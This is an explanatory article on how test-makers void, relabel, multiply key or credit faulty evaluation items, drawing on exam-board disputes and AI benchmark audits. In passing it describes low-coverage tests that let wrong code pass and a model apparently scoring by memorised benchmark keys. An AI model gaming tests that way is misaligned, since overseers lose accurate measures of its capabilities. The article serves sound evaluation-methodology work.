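# Voiding, relabeling or forcing an answer on ill-posed evaluation items

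## What is an ill-posed test item, and what can be done with it?

A test is a series of items, each consisting of a question or task, its instructions and a grading method. The candidate may be a student or an AI model. A test for models is usually called a benchmark, a fixed set of items that researchers give to many models to compare them. Every item also needs a key, the standard for scoring the response. For a multiple-choice question, the key is the official answer. For a programming task, it is normally a set of automated tests, hidden from the candidate, that run the candidate's code.

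An item is ill-posed when its wording, key or grading does not determine which responses are correct. Such faults often become apparent only after the responses are in, and whoever runs the test then has to decide how to score those responses.

With AI models, that decision can affect more than a ranking. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or could act autonomously in risky ways. The developer may use the result to decide whether to release the model or what safeguards to give it. Ordinary coding benchmarks can inform the same decisions. OpenAI adapted one, SWE-bench, for its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists among the reasons for the changes that the original tests could reject correct solutions.

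### The kinds of fault

An invented exam question reads, "At what temperature does pure water boil at sea level? (A) 50 °C (B) 90 °C (C) 100 °C (D) 120 °C." The key is C. An invented programming task reads, "Write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers. It must not crash when the list is empty." The hidden tests run the function on a range of lists, then on an empty one, where they accept any result but a crash. Both items are sound and meet the standard that Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) set in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* for their revision of a widely used coding benchmark: every response that satisfies the instruction passes, and every other response fails.

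A small change can spoil the exam question. If a clerk enters D on the answer sheet, the item has a wrong key. If the printer turns 100 °C into 10 °C, no option is correct. If someone replaces option D with 212 °F, which is the same temperature as 100 °C, two answers are defensible but the key credits only one. Having many correct answers is a problem only when the key leaves some of them out. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, lists open-ended evaluations, which have many possible correct responses, as a normal format.

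Missing information is harder to judge. If a question asks for the boiling point of water "on a mountain" instead of "at sea level", the candidate needs to know the height, because water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres. If the question simply omits "at sea level", most teachers would still call it sound, because readers conventionally assume sea level. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks, and counted a missing assumption as a fault only when the intended answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and likewise let an assumption go unstated if it is standard in the field. Both rules still require judgement about what a competent reader may take for granted.

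The programming task can also have a strict test, an automated check that rejects correct solutions because it requires details the task never stated. Suppose the task asks only that a function not crash on an empty list, but a hidden test requires it to return the special value "None". A function that returns zero is correct but fails. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) suggests identifying strict tests by imagining competent developers who have read the task but have seen neither the tests nor the original solution, and asking whether every correct fix they might write would pass.

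Real cases resemble the invented one. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes a task whose tests load a function named "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails before the tests check what it does. In another task, the description covers one bug but the tests check for three. Correct written answers can fail too. Ansari and colleagues found that a physics benchmark's formula-matching grader gave no credit for the rope tension P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out that grading faults take more work to find than wrong keys, since a reviewer has to read the responses as well as the question.

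A low-coverage test does the opposite and lets incomplete or wrong solutions pass. If the hidden tests for the averaging task used only the list 4, 4, 4 and the empty list, a function that returned the first number it found could get full marks. Dan and colleagues report a task to add a cache (a store of recent results) where the tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never saved or retrieved anything would pass.

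An item can also have a broken environment, in which the test setup determines the score regardless of what the candidate wrote. In one such task, the grading machine lacked a piece of security software, so it skipped a test, and the grading script counted the skip as a failure.

A low-coverage test is much easier to prove faulty than one that is too strict, because one wrong solution that passes is enough to expose it. *TestJack* (2026), an auditing method for coding benchmarks, looks for a "witness", a demonstration anyone can replay that a passing solution violates a requirement of the task. A test that is too strict leaves no such evidence, since a failed solution may be correct work that the test rejected, or it may just be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu observe that telling the two apart means judging the code against an informally worded description.

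### Items that are merely hard, and items with no answer by design

When most candidates fail an item, the item may be faulty or the candidates may not know the material. The point-biserial correlation, which measures how closely success on one question goes with a high score on the whole exam, gives a first hint of which. Mehvar (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Grade Adjustment or Curving*, simulated a 25-question exam in which only five of 20 students get a certain question right. When those five tend to be weaker students, the correlation is −0.315 and the question is suspect. When they are mostly the strongest students, the correlation is +0.578, and the question is very hard but still separates stronger students from weaker ones.

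A number like this can only prompt a review. Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education*, looked at exam items that a Bangkok medical school had to correct. Standard cut-offs for difficulty and correlation missed 11 of the 77 items that had both figures. Items with two right answers were especially likely to look sound on these measures. A sound item can also look flawed. Truong and colleagues show that a sound item should correlate positively with the total score if a single ability underlies the whole score, but a benchmark that mixes different skills can contain sound items that do not.

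Telling a hard programming task from a faulty one requires looking at the surrounding code. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that when OpenAI audited a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, it gave its AI investigators access to each task's full software project. Much apparent ambiguity goes away once a developer studies the neighbouring files and the project's conventions. Needing to do that reading makes a task difficult, but not faulty.

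Other items have no answer because researchers built them that way. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and her owner asks how much to give her. The question can't be answered without the dog's weight, so the right response is abstention, a refusal to answer that is recorded as one. *AbstentionBench* counts abstention broadly, including both "I don't know" and replies that point out what is missing. Some of its items are ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The intact originals are also in the set, so a model cannot do well by declining everything. In the version that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used, 3,678 of 8,220 prompts were unanswerable.

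The dog question is well-posed in that setting because the key defines what a correct response is. The same question, word for word, would be ill-posed in an arithmetic test with "150 mg" as the key.

### The possible responses

Reviewers who find a fault have seven broad options. Each suits some faults better than others and rests on a belief about where the truth can be found.

| Response | Fault it fits | What it assumes |
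|---|---|---|
| Void: leave the item out of the score, so that the maximum falls | No correct answer; missing information; grading that nobody can mend | No response to this item is usable evidence, including those that earned the mark |
| Relabel: replace the key and score the same responses again | Wrong key | One correct key exists and the reviewers now have it |
| Multiple key: accept any of several answers | Several defensible answers | The reviewers can list every defensible answer, and the rest are wrong |
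| Credit-all: give every candidate the mark, with the maximum unchanged | No correct answer, or a fault that touched everyone | Nobody should lose by the fault, even if some gain an unearned mark |
| Repair and rerun: rewrite the item or its tests and give it to the candidates again | Missing information; strict or low-coverage test; broken environment | The intended question is recoverable, and the candidates can sit it again |
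| Keep the original scoring | An alleged fault that does not hold up, or one that changes almost nothing | The key is right, or consistency with earlier scores outweighs the error |
| Record the disagreement: mark the item as uncertain and report it separately | Experts cannot agree | Nobody yet knows the truth |

Voiding an item takes a mark away from candidates who earned one, so Mehvar reserves it for questions with a fundamental flaw, where even the "correct" answers did not deserve credit. If other answers are also right, he would accept them too. For a question that is sound but harder than intended, he suggests a bonus point for the whole class. Unlike credit-all, this gives an extra point even to students who already had the mark. *Dealing with flawed items in examinations* (Möltner, 2018) describes how German state medical exams void unanswerable items for everyone but count an item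 with several right answers only for the candidates who got it right. At the Bangkok medical school, accepting multiple keys or correcting the key made up almost nine-tenths of the corrections, and removing the item was the rarest remedy.

The boundary between relabeling and repair matters a good deal for programming tasks. If reviewers change only the hidden tests, they are in effect relabeling, because they can run the new tests on saved solutions, as Aggarwal and Hu did with 2,186 failed solutions. If reviewers change the instructions, they are repairing the task, and the models have to try again because the saved solutions were written for the old instructions.

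Changing the tests can also introduce errors, since a looser test may accept wrong work and a stricter one may reject correct work. SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen weak tests, ran into the second problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that 53 of 500 tasks had problematic added tests, which the project had to revise or remove.

Dan and colleagues avoided most of that risk by barely changing the tests. Where a test required something that the instruction did not mention, their engineers added the requirement to the instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then attempted the task from the new text, and they kept the repair only if that solution passed. They discarded tasks in which stating the requirement would have revealed the solution. This policy is cautious but labor-intensive, and it shrinks the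 benchmark. Of the 200 tasks that their audits had flagged, they discarded 89 and repaired 68.

They left the other 43 as they were. Keeping the original scoring can be reasonable even when an item is faulty. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks whose tests require an unstated detail, such as the exact wording of an error message, but nearly all the leading coding systems pass them. The systems make the expected choice anyway, so correcting the tests would hardly change any scores.

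When experts remain divided, recording the disagreement is the most candid option, but it does not produce a score. Zhai and colleagues were left with 689 questions they could neither confirm nor fix, which they published as a separate group, labeling each with the source of the doubt and the kind of expertise that might resolve it. Anyone who wants a single score for a model still has to decide whether to count those 689.

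### Who has to answer

Forcing an answer means demanding one definite answer or verdict and scoring it, even though the item may not support one. An evaluation can force an answer from the candidate, a human grader or a model grader, which is an AI model that scores another model's responses.

Students can usually leave a question blank. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of 21 scoring methods, found none that deducts marks for an omitted item. AI models often have less freedom to decline a question. All six benchmarks in the physics audit expect a definite final answer, so a model that correctly objects to a missing boundary condition would score zero, just like a model that gets the physics wrong.

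Human graders have more freedom if the organisers allow it. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had five engineers review each flagged task and let them pass on cases in which they had low confidence. Dan and colleagues let their engineers mark an alleged fault as valid, partly valid or invalid.

Model graders often have only two choices. *AbstentionBench* tests whether models know when not to answer, and its grader must output "yes" or "no" to whether a response was an abstention, with no option to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the grader's accuracy at 88% on a human-labelled sample. When the item itself is at fault, a forced verdict also hides the fault, because the record shows only whether the response was right or wrong. Aggarwal and Hu recover some of the missing information by having two models from different companies rate how strict each task's tests are, on a scale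 from 1 to 4. They mark a task as uncertain if the ratings differ by two points or more, which applied to 57 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each model still had to give a number, though, so if both are unsure but give the same rating, the record doesn't show their doubt.

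## What do exam boards do with a faulty question?

Exam boards were correcting faulty questions long before anyone tested an AI model. Their decisions can affect who gets into medical school or who gets promoted, so candidates challenge them, sometimes in court. The boards and judges then have to give reasons. When candidates compete for a fixed number of places, almost every remedy helps some at the expense of others.

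### Leaving the question out

On 1 May 1982, about 300,000 American students taking the SAT, a university entrance test, were given this problem. Circle A has one third the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B. How many revolutions does A make before its centre first returns to its starting point? The options were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9. The College Board, which sponsors the test, listed 3 as the correct answer because B's circumference is three times A's.

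The answer should have been 4. If A has radius r, then B has radius 3r, and A's centre travels along a circle of radius 4r, a distance of 8πr. A rolling circle turns once each time its centre travels 2πr, so A turns 8πr ÷ 2πr = 4 times. It would turn three times along a straight line as long as B's circumference, and going round B adds one more turn. Anyone can check the effect with two identical coins, because one coin turns twice when it rolls once around the other.

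Three New York high-school students found the mistake independently. According to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982), the College Board voided the question, began recalculating the mathematics scores and told 3,000 colleges to expect new results. It expected most scores to stay the same and some to change by up to 10 points on the 200-to-800 scale. Students who chose 3 lost credit for the reasoning the question's writers wanted. Students who worked out 4 no longer lost a mark, but they did not get back the time they spent looking for 4 among the options.

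Researchers at ETS, which developed the SAT for the College Board, then analysed the item in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* (Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers, 1983). They examined the responses of more than 100,000 students and ran two small studies with a physical model of the circles. They concluded that the item could count as ambiguous because it specified no frame of reference, though almost no one had noticed. A turns four times as seen from above, but three times relative to the line between the two centres, which itself makes one full turn. The original key is right in the second frame. The College Board voided the item because it thought the correct answer was missing, but voiding also suits an ambiguous item because nobody has to decide which frame the students should have used.

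Voiding questions can also give different scores to candidates who had tied. Suppose Ana and Ben each score 21 out of 25 (84%) on a university exam, and the lecturer then voids three questions. Ana had answered all three correctly, so her score falls to 18 out of 22 (82%). Ben had answered all three incorrectly, so his rises to 21 out of 22 (95%).

If a university forbids lecturers to remove questions after an exam, nobody loses a mark they have already earned, and the lecturer can still correct a wrong key or accept a further answer. A university that allows removal can reply that the three questions were never good evidence of anything, and that Ben did better on the other 22. Ankara University's rules for an entrance exam make the remedy depend on the fault. If a commission finds an error in the key, the item stays and the corrected answer counts. The university drops cancelled items and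 calculates scores from the rest.

### One correct answer or two

India's medical colleges admit students through the National Eligibility cum Entrance Test, or NEET. In 2024 more than 2.3 million candidates competed for about 108,000 places. Each of the test's 180 questions was worth four marks, for a maximum of 720. A wrong answer scored minus one, and a blank scored zero.

One physics question gave two statements. Statement I was that atoms are electrically neutral because they contain equal numbers of positive and negative charges. Statement II was that atoms of each element are stable and emit their characteristic spectrum. The National Testing Agency, which runs the exam, at first accepted only option 4, that only Statement I is correct (atoms of radioactive elements are not stable). Candidates who chose option 2, that both statements are correct, protested that an older edition of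 the standard school textbook supported their answer. The agency then accepted both options.

The agency had published rules for such cases before the exam. If a question has two correct options, candidates who marked either one get four marks. If no option is correct, or the agency finds the question wrong or drops it, every candidate gets four marks, including those who left it blank. The agency cited the two-answer rule to defend accepting more than one answer. It argued that since the rule was public, candidates could not claim they had skipped the question because it had two correct answers.

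Other candidates objected to the change in a court case mainly about a leaked exam paper. Accepting both options 2 and 4 turned a loss of one mark into a gain of four for anyone who had marked option 2, and the objectors argued that this could have deprived others of a place. In *Vanshika Yadav Versus Union of India & Ors*, Chief Justice Chandrachud (2024) had the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi appoint three experts, who reported within a day that only option 4 was correct. He added that the two options are mutually exclusive. He considered the question sound and attributed the problem to an outdated textbook, so in his view the agency could not rely on its rules for faulty questions. An earlier ruling favoured deleting ambiguous questions, but he saw no flaw in this one that would justify deletion. He ordered the agency to restore the single key and recalculate everyone's rank.

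The Wire reported that the number of candidates sharing the top mark fell from 61 to 17. A candidate with a perfect 720 who had marked option 2 dropped to 715. The experts had established which answer is true, but that does not settle who should bear the consequences of an error in an official textbook. Under the ruling, candidates who had trusted the textbook lost marks.

A year later the same court considered six questions from the Common Law Admission Test, a law school entrance exam that expects candidates to answer by reasoning from passages they are given. In *Siddhi Sandeep Ladda Versus Consortium of National Law Universities and Another*, Justice Gavai (2025) noted that courts are generally reluctant to interfere in academic matters, but changed the scoring of five of the six questions.

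Gavai ordered marks for two answers, (c) and the original key (d), to a question about who must protect natural resources. The passage gave that duty to the state and "its residents", while option (c) gave it to the state and citizens. The universities that run the exam had rejected (c), arguing that residents are not the same as citizens. Gavai wrote that the court was "amazed" by this argument.

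Gavai was stricter about a question on an agreement signed by a child. A lower court had voided the question because candidates would need to know some law to answer it. Gavai reinstated it with "voidable" as the only correct answer, meaning that the agreement holds until the child rejects it, because a candidate could work that out from the passage. But Indian law has treated a child's agreement as void from the outset since a ruling in 1903, so candidates who knew the law could lose marks by choosing "void", which was one of the options.

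In the NEET ruling the court put scientific accuracy above an old textbook, but here it relied on the passage rather than the law. The two decisions are consistent if the correct answer depends on what the exam tells candidates to rely on. Law school applicants had a passage to reason from, whereas the NEET question was about atoms and had no passage.

Gavai kept the answer key for one question and voided the other three. One of the voided questions was about a seating plan, and the universities had already deleted a similar question on the same plan. Another asked for women's wages in Goa, given that men earned Rs. 335 and that the gap was 61%. Gavai thought the mathematics was too detailed for a multiple-choice test. The options were arguably the bigger problem, because 335 ÷ 1.61 is about 208, so a candidate had to choose between "Rs. 204 approx." and "None of these".

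The last question depended on the one about wages, and three of the four versions of the paper also contained a wrong cross-reference. The lower court had awarded marks only to candidates with those three versions. The universities offered to withdraw the question from all four instead, so that everyone would have the same maximum score, and Gavai agreed.

### Questions with no correct answer

South Korea's exam board at first insisted on an answer to a question whose conditions were impossible. The question came from Life Science II, part of the national university entrance exam for 2022, held in November 2021. It gave seven conditions describing two animal populations. Candidates had to work out which population was in Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, meaning its genetic make-up stays the same from one generation to the next, and then judge three statements.

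Kim explains in *Contradictory but Hard to Understand* that the question's writers specified that one of two gene variants, B and B*, was dominant, but not which one. They also specified that B was equally common in both populations. Candidates therefore had to try several cases, and one case required population I to contain −10 animals with a certain genotype. No pair of populations could meet all the conditions. Most candidates who noticed the contradiction did so while checking their work. Those who skipped the check could still reach the official answer, option 5.

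The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation, which sets the exam, reviewed objections to 76 questions and changed none of them. According to Han, in *CSAT Objections 'All No Issues'*, about 24.6% of candidates had answered this question "correctly". The institute conceded that the conditions might be incomplete but held that the question could still distinguish levels of achievement. Of the 16 professors and teachers it had consulted, one withheld judgement. The other 15 acknowledged a contradiction but considered option 5 the best choice, and they doubted that candidates would use the condition that exposed the problem during the exam.

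The institute's defence has some merit, because an entrance exam exists to rank candidates and a flawed question can still help to do that. But 92 candidates sued and won. Choi reports in *Court Cancels Decision on Correct Answer for CSAT Life Science II Question* that the judges saw no meaningful difference in academic ability between candidates who chose option 5 and those who did not. Some had used a logical method other than the intended one and had run into the contradiction. To get the mark, they would have had to ignore a stated condition or accept a negative number of animals. The judges also worried that future candidates would have to wonder whether an impossibility was a mistake or deliberate, and might train themselves to guess the setter's method.

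Exam data, such as the point-biserial correlation, could have tested the judges' claim about ability. Their worry about future candidates would stand even if stronger candidates did choose option 5 more often, because the key would still have given some candidates a reason not to check their work.

The institute did not appeal. Its head resigned, and it gave every candidate the mark. Those who had chosen option 5 gained nothing and lost ground to everyone else, because the exam reports a standard score, which measures how far a candidate is from the average, and the average had gone up. Han reports in *Retake Grading* that the highest standard score fell from 69 to 68, and the number of candidates with it rose from 6 to 13. The boundary for grade 1 went up by a point, which cut the number of candidates in that grade from 309 to 269. Grade 2 shrank from 587 to 508, while grade 3 grew from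 637 to 746.

The institute denied harming candidates whose scores had dropped, since it had not yet issued official scores for the subject, according to Han in *Life Science II 'No Correct Answer', All Marked Correct*. But it had announced the original grade boundaries five days earlier, so candidates near a boundary could work out what they had lost because of the change.

When candidates had to resit NEET in June 2026, India's testing agency also set a question whose four options were all wrong. It asked for the length of a wire from the reading on a vernier calliper, a precise measuring tool. According to Kerala Kaumudi's *NEET UG re-exam* (2026), the agency decided to exclude the question and give every candidate four marks for it, whether or not they had attempted it. This is credit-all, although news reports described the question as dropped. Voiding it would have produced the same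 ranking with lower totals.

Lalitha (2026), in *Re-NEET blunders*, also reported a question with two answers. *NEET UG result likely tonight* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the final key dropped one physics question and came with eight bonus marks, the value of two questions. One student petitioned the Supreme Court over six answers the student considered inconsistent with the school syllabus, but the court dismissed the petition (Choudhury, *Supreme Court dismisses plea challenging six answers in NEET-UG 2026 re-exam*).

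### Letting candidates keep the better result

Some boards try to correct an exam without lowering anyone's result. In October 2017, many British police officers who sat the exam to become inspectors criticised it for errors and obscure questions. The College of Policing, which runs the exam, judged four of the 140 questions unsuitable and removed them. Officers passed if they scored 65% of the marks on either the original 140 questions or the remaining 136, so nobody failed because of the removal.

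*Thirty-nine more pass inspectors' exam after removal of questions* (Hearty, 2018) reports that 39 more officers passed because the questions were removed. The College said it aimed to avoid disadvantaging anyone, but some officers complained that they had failed with more correct answers than colleagues who had passed. An example with four invented officers shows how that could happen, and also shows another odd result.

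| Officer | Correct among the 136 kept | Correct among the 4 removed | Share of 140 | Share of 136 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 86 | 4 | 64.3% | 63.2% | Fail |
| Brown | 89 | 0 | 63.6% | 65.4% | Pass |
| Clark | 87 | 4 | 65.0% | 64.0% | Pass |
| Davies | 88 | 0 | 62.9% | 64.7% | Fail |

Ahmed has 90 correct answers and fails, while Brown has 89 and passes. This is defensible because Brown did better on the questions that the College still trusted. The results of Clark and Davies are harder to defend. Davies has one more correct answer than Clark among the trusted questions, yet fails, because Clark can still use four marks from questions that the College had declared unsuitable. If the College had credited all four questions to everyone, Davies would have passed too, with 92 out of 140.

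Earlier the same year, candidates for promotion to sergeant in Northern Ireland had received full marks for twelve anomalous questions, according to Police Professional's *Anger over obscure questions and errors on inspectors’ exam*. Israel's national testing institute, NITE, gave a guarantee like the College's when it disqualified a mathematics question with incomplete information from an April 2024 university entrance test. Some scores rose by a few points and none fell. Simply voiding a question usually lowers somebody's score, so a board that wants no score to fall generally has to let candidates keep the better of two results.

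The College of Policing has since adopted a rule of removing a fixed number of questions, which leaves much less room for dispute. Under the 2026 edition of its *NPPF step two legal examinations candidate handbook* (2021), the exam has 150 questions, and a panel removes the ten that performed least well, so all candidates are scored out of 140. The College does not reveal which questions it removed and accepts no appeals about them.

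Everyone now has the same maximum mark, and nobody can keep a mark from a removed question. However, always removing ten questions is a weakness. If only three are faulty, seven sound ones are removed too, and if fifteen are faulty, at least five remain. The rule also relies on poor performance to reveal a fault, but the Bangkok medical school's records showed that a question with two right answers can easily look sound on the usual statistics.

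### How a fault can spread through equating

An exam that runs several times a year may be harder on one occasion than on another. Equating adjusts scores or pass marks to make sittings comparable. One method is to reuse some questions, called anchor items, whose difficulty the board already knows. The board estimates candidates' ability from their performance on these items. If they do better on the new questions than expected for their ability, those questions must be fairly easy, and the board raises the pass mark.

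A board that voids an item or credits everyone for it therefore has to decide whether to equate the test again. Dorans (1983), in *Effects on Score Distribution of Deleting an Unkeyable Item From a Test*, used a formal model and real SAT data to analyse both remedies, with and without new equating. He called both "item deletion". The effect on a candidate's score depends on the properties of the item and the test, the candidate's own response and the rules for rounding. Because the SAT reports scores in steps of 10, a small change in the underlying score may leave the reported score alone or move it by 10 points. Dorans also showed that the choice of remedy and the decision about equating interact, so a board has to consider them together.

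In 2023, a clerical mistake in a British medical exam led, through equating, to wrong results for candidates it had not directly affected. The exam was the second written paper for doctors who want to become members of the Royal Colleges of Physicians. It has 200 questions with five options each. For security, the Federation that runs the exam for the colleges does not send the real answer key to the company that delivers it. The company's software needs an answer for every question, so the file lists A as a dummy answer for all of them.

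After the September sitting, staff in effect gave most of the exam a multiple key by accident when they added the real key without first deleting the dummy answers, which were all A. *Independent Review of the Federation of Royal Colleges of Physicians 2023 Assessment* (McLachlan, 2025) found that about 80% of the questions then had two accepted answers, the right one and A. A was the right answer to the rest.

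Candidates who took the exam in the UK gained a mark wherever they had wrongly chosen A, and 222 of them passed who should have failed. The Federation received overseas candidates' results by a different route and scored them correctly. But it sets the pass mark for everyone using only UK candidates' performance. The inflated UK scores raised that mark slightly, and 61 overseas candidates failed who should have passed. Of 1,451 candidates, 283 got the wrong result.

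There were warning signs before the results went out. The pass rate for UK graduates was 96%, about three standard deviations above the 81.2% average for the previous ten sittings. None of those sittings had been more than two standard deviations from that average. The chair of the exam board queried the figure. Staff suspected a leak because some questions had appeared in commercial study materials in 2017, but they found no evidence of one. According to MRCP(UK), the body responsible for the exam, the investigation focused on the distribution of scores, which did not look exceptionally unusual, so the results stood.

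The average point-biserial correlation would have been a better clue. It was about three standard deviations below its usual level, since a question that accepts a wrong answer is worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones. McLachlan points out that a high pass rate alone should not lower the average. But the Federation did not routinely calculate it, and found the mistake only in February 2025, while looking into an unrelated one.

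The Federation checks the correlation for individual questions. If a question separates candidates poorly, the chair may remove it and score the exam out of 199, which McLachlan describes as standard procedure in high-stakes exams. In this case the Federation did not need to void any questions, because the real key existed and could be applied to the saved responses.

### Taking the exam again

By the time the Federation had the right scores, the results were 17 months old. The 222 doctors who had wrongly passed had to resit the exam to progress in their training, including those who had only narrowly missed the pass mark. The Federation refunded their fees, offered free resits and removed the affected attempt from their records. Doctors who already had higher specialty training posts could keep them, but those applying for one had to withdraw until they passed. About 50 affected candidates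 gave evidence to McLachlan, and some felt that the disruption had made a resit harder to pass. A resit measures what candidates know when they take it, under their circumstances at that time, so it cannot fully replace the result they should have had in 2023.

Late corrections can also affect people other than the rescored candidates. In an earlier Korean case, candidates lost their first lawsuit over a geography question and won on appeal only in October 2014, almost a year after the exam. The institute recalculated the scores, and universities had to admit additional students, as Asia Economy's *If the Court Continues to Decide CSAT Answers* recounts.

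India's testing agency offered a quicker resit in 2024 to 1,563 NEET candidates who had lost exam time at their centres. It had originally given them compensatory marks, but withdrew these after other candidates challenged them. Each affected candidate could then keep their original score without the extra marks or take a new test, whose score would count even if it was lower. Chandrachud records that the court considered this fair. The court refused to order a new exam for everyone over the leaked paper, partly because that would have disrupted admissions for more than two million students.

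Potenza and Stocking (1994), in *Flawed Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found that retesting candidates from a pool without the flawed items was no practical improvement on the usual remedies. A resit seems most attractive in an adaptive test because a computer chooses each question according to the candidate's answers so far. A flawed item can therefore influence which questions come next, and voiding it afterwards does not restore the questions the candidate would otherwise have seen.

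## How does each rule change a score?

Four quantities determine how a remedy changes a score. The flaw rate, r, is the share of a test's items that are ill-posed or wrongly keyed. The candidate's accuracy on the sound items is a. On the faulty items, b is the share of the candidate's responses that match the faulty keys, and c is the share that match the keys after reviewers correct them.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and 20 of them have wrong keys, so r = 0.2. Model A gets 64 of the 80 sound items right (a = 0.8) and matches the wrong key on 4 of the 20 faulty items (b = 0.2). With corrected keys, it gets 14 of those 20 right (c = 0.7).

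| Rule | Formula | Calculation for A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original scoring | (1 − r)a + rb | (64 + 4) ÷ 100 | 68% |
| Void | a | 64 ÷ 80 | 80% |
| Credit-all | (1 − r)a + r | (64 + 20) ÷ 100 | 84% |
| Relabel | (1 − r)a + rc | (64 + 14) ÷ 100 | 78% |

A's responses are the same in every row. A would cross a 75% threshold under every rule except keeping the original scoring. The table assumes that reviewers checked all 100 items, since reviewing only the items A failed would miss the four faulty keys that A matched.

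Voiding changes the score from (1 − r)a + rb to a, a difference of r(a − b). For A that is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 points. Voiding lowers the score if b is greater than a, as it did for Ana, the student who had all three voided questions right. Relabeling changes a score by r(c − b), which can also be negative. Crediting everyone adds r(1 − b), so it never lowers a score.

A real correction follows the same arithmetic. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrected a test in which AI systems pick the dictionary sense that a word has in a sentence. It changed 211 of 4,861 labels from an earlier revision, so r was 4.3%. On those 211 items, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose by 75.8 percentage points. The formula predicts a gain of 3.3 points on the whole test, which matches the reported gain.

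All four formulas can be written as (1 − r)a plus r times some success rate on the faulty items. For that rate, keeping uses b, relabeling uses c, and crediting everyone uses 1. Voiding uses a, because a equals (1 − r)a + ra. Although voiding ignores the faulty items, it isn't neutral, because it gives A the same score as assuming that A would have got 80% of them right if they had been sound.

### When two models change places

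Model B gets only 60 of the 80 sound items right, but it matches 12 of the 20 faulty keys. B leads A by 72% to 68% if the benchmark keeps the faulty items, but A leads by 80% to 75% if it voids them.

Relabeling is even worse for B. If each item has only one correct answer, a response that matched the wrong key cannot also match the right one, so b + c cannot exceed 1. B's 12 matches become errors. Even if its other eight responses are all correct, B scores only 68%, against 78% for A.

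Reviewers who add the corrected answer without removing the old one create a multiple key, and B keeps its 12 marks. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect of this choice on ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that an AI image classifier had failed to identify. When Guo kept the old labels and added the objects that human annotators had found, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the annotators' labels and left out pictures with no valid category, it rose from 64.3% to just 65.3%. In the second case, the model gained marks for objects it had recognised correctly but lost 13% of its earlier successes because the objects it had named were not in the pictures.

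If the items have five options each, random guessing would match about four of the 20 faulty keys, as A did. B matched 12, and may have memorised the answers from training data that included the benchmark and its keys. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes checking for memorisation by giving models each item in both its original wording and a paraphrase. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the item should do better on the original. As the title indicates, memorisation seldom changes the order of models, so a reversal like B's may be uncommon.

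Corrections do sometimes reverse a ranking. On the original labels of the word-sense test, a specialised system called SANDWiCH beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 86.6% to 85.4%. After two rounds of corrections, the same saved responses scored 85.2% for SANDWiCH and 95.6% for GPT-5.5. Variants of GPT-5.5 had helped choose which labels the human experts reviewed, which might have favoured it. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after that selection, gained almost as much.

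SANDWiCH could share the test's errors without having been trained on the test. Philippov and colleagues had AI models relabel a standard training corpus for such systems, and the new labels differed from about 21% of the existing ones. Three older systems that they retrained on the new labels improved, even when scored against the test's original labels. A system can evidently learn annotators' habits from training data and repeat them on a test. Philippov and colleagues did not retrain SANDWiCH, so this is only a plausible explanation for its result.

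Voiding the faulty items and crediting everyone for them, the two remedies that Dorans compared for the SAT, always rank candidates in the same order here, because both scores depend only on a. But crediting everyone narrows the gaps between scores. A leads B by 5 points if the benchmark voids the faulty items and by 4 if it credits them, because the credited items add the same 20 marks to both scores. In general, crediting multiplies the lead by 1 − r. If half the items were faulty, a 10-point lead would become 5 points, and a model that got every sound item wrong would score 50%.

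Crediting everyone also makes a fixed threshold easier to reach. A model needs 60 of the 80 sound items to score 75% after voiding, but only 55 if it automatically gets credit for the other 20. Keeping the same standard under credit-all therefore requires a higher threshold, in this case 80%.

B overtakes A under the original scoring because it matches eight more faulty keys than A, which outweighs A's lead of four on the sound items. If B had matched only seven faulty keys, A would have led under all four rules. No rule changes the order of two models if the one that leads on the sound items does at least as well on the faulty ones, under both the old and the corrected keys. The order also stays the same if its lead on the sound items is larger than the number of faulty items the two models answered differently, because identical answers get the same score under any key.

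This is why corrections often change scores more than rankings. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that removing mislabeled pictures from ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, did not change how models ranked by top-5 accuracy, which counts a response as right if the label is among the model's five best guesses. The ranking changed drastically when models were scored only on the pictures with correctable labels. In that subset r is 1, so it has no sound items to keep the ranking stable.

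Guo likewise saw only small changes when accepting just the objects that annotators had found. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. If there were no ties, about 3.5% of model pairs switched order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

### Worst-case bounds

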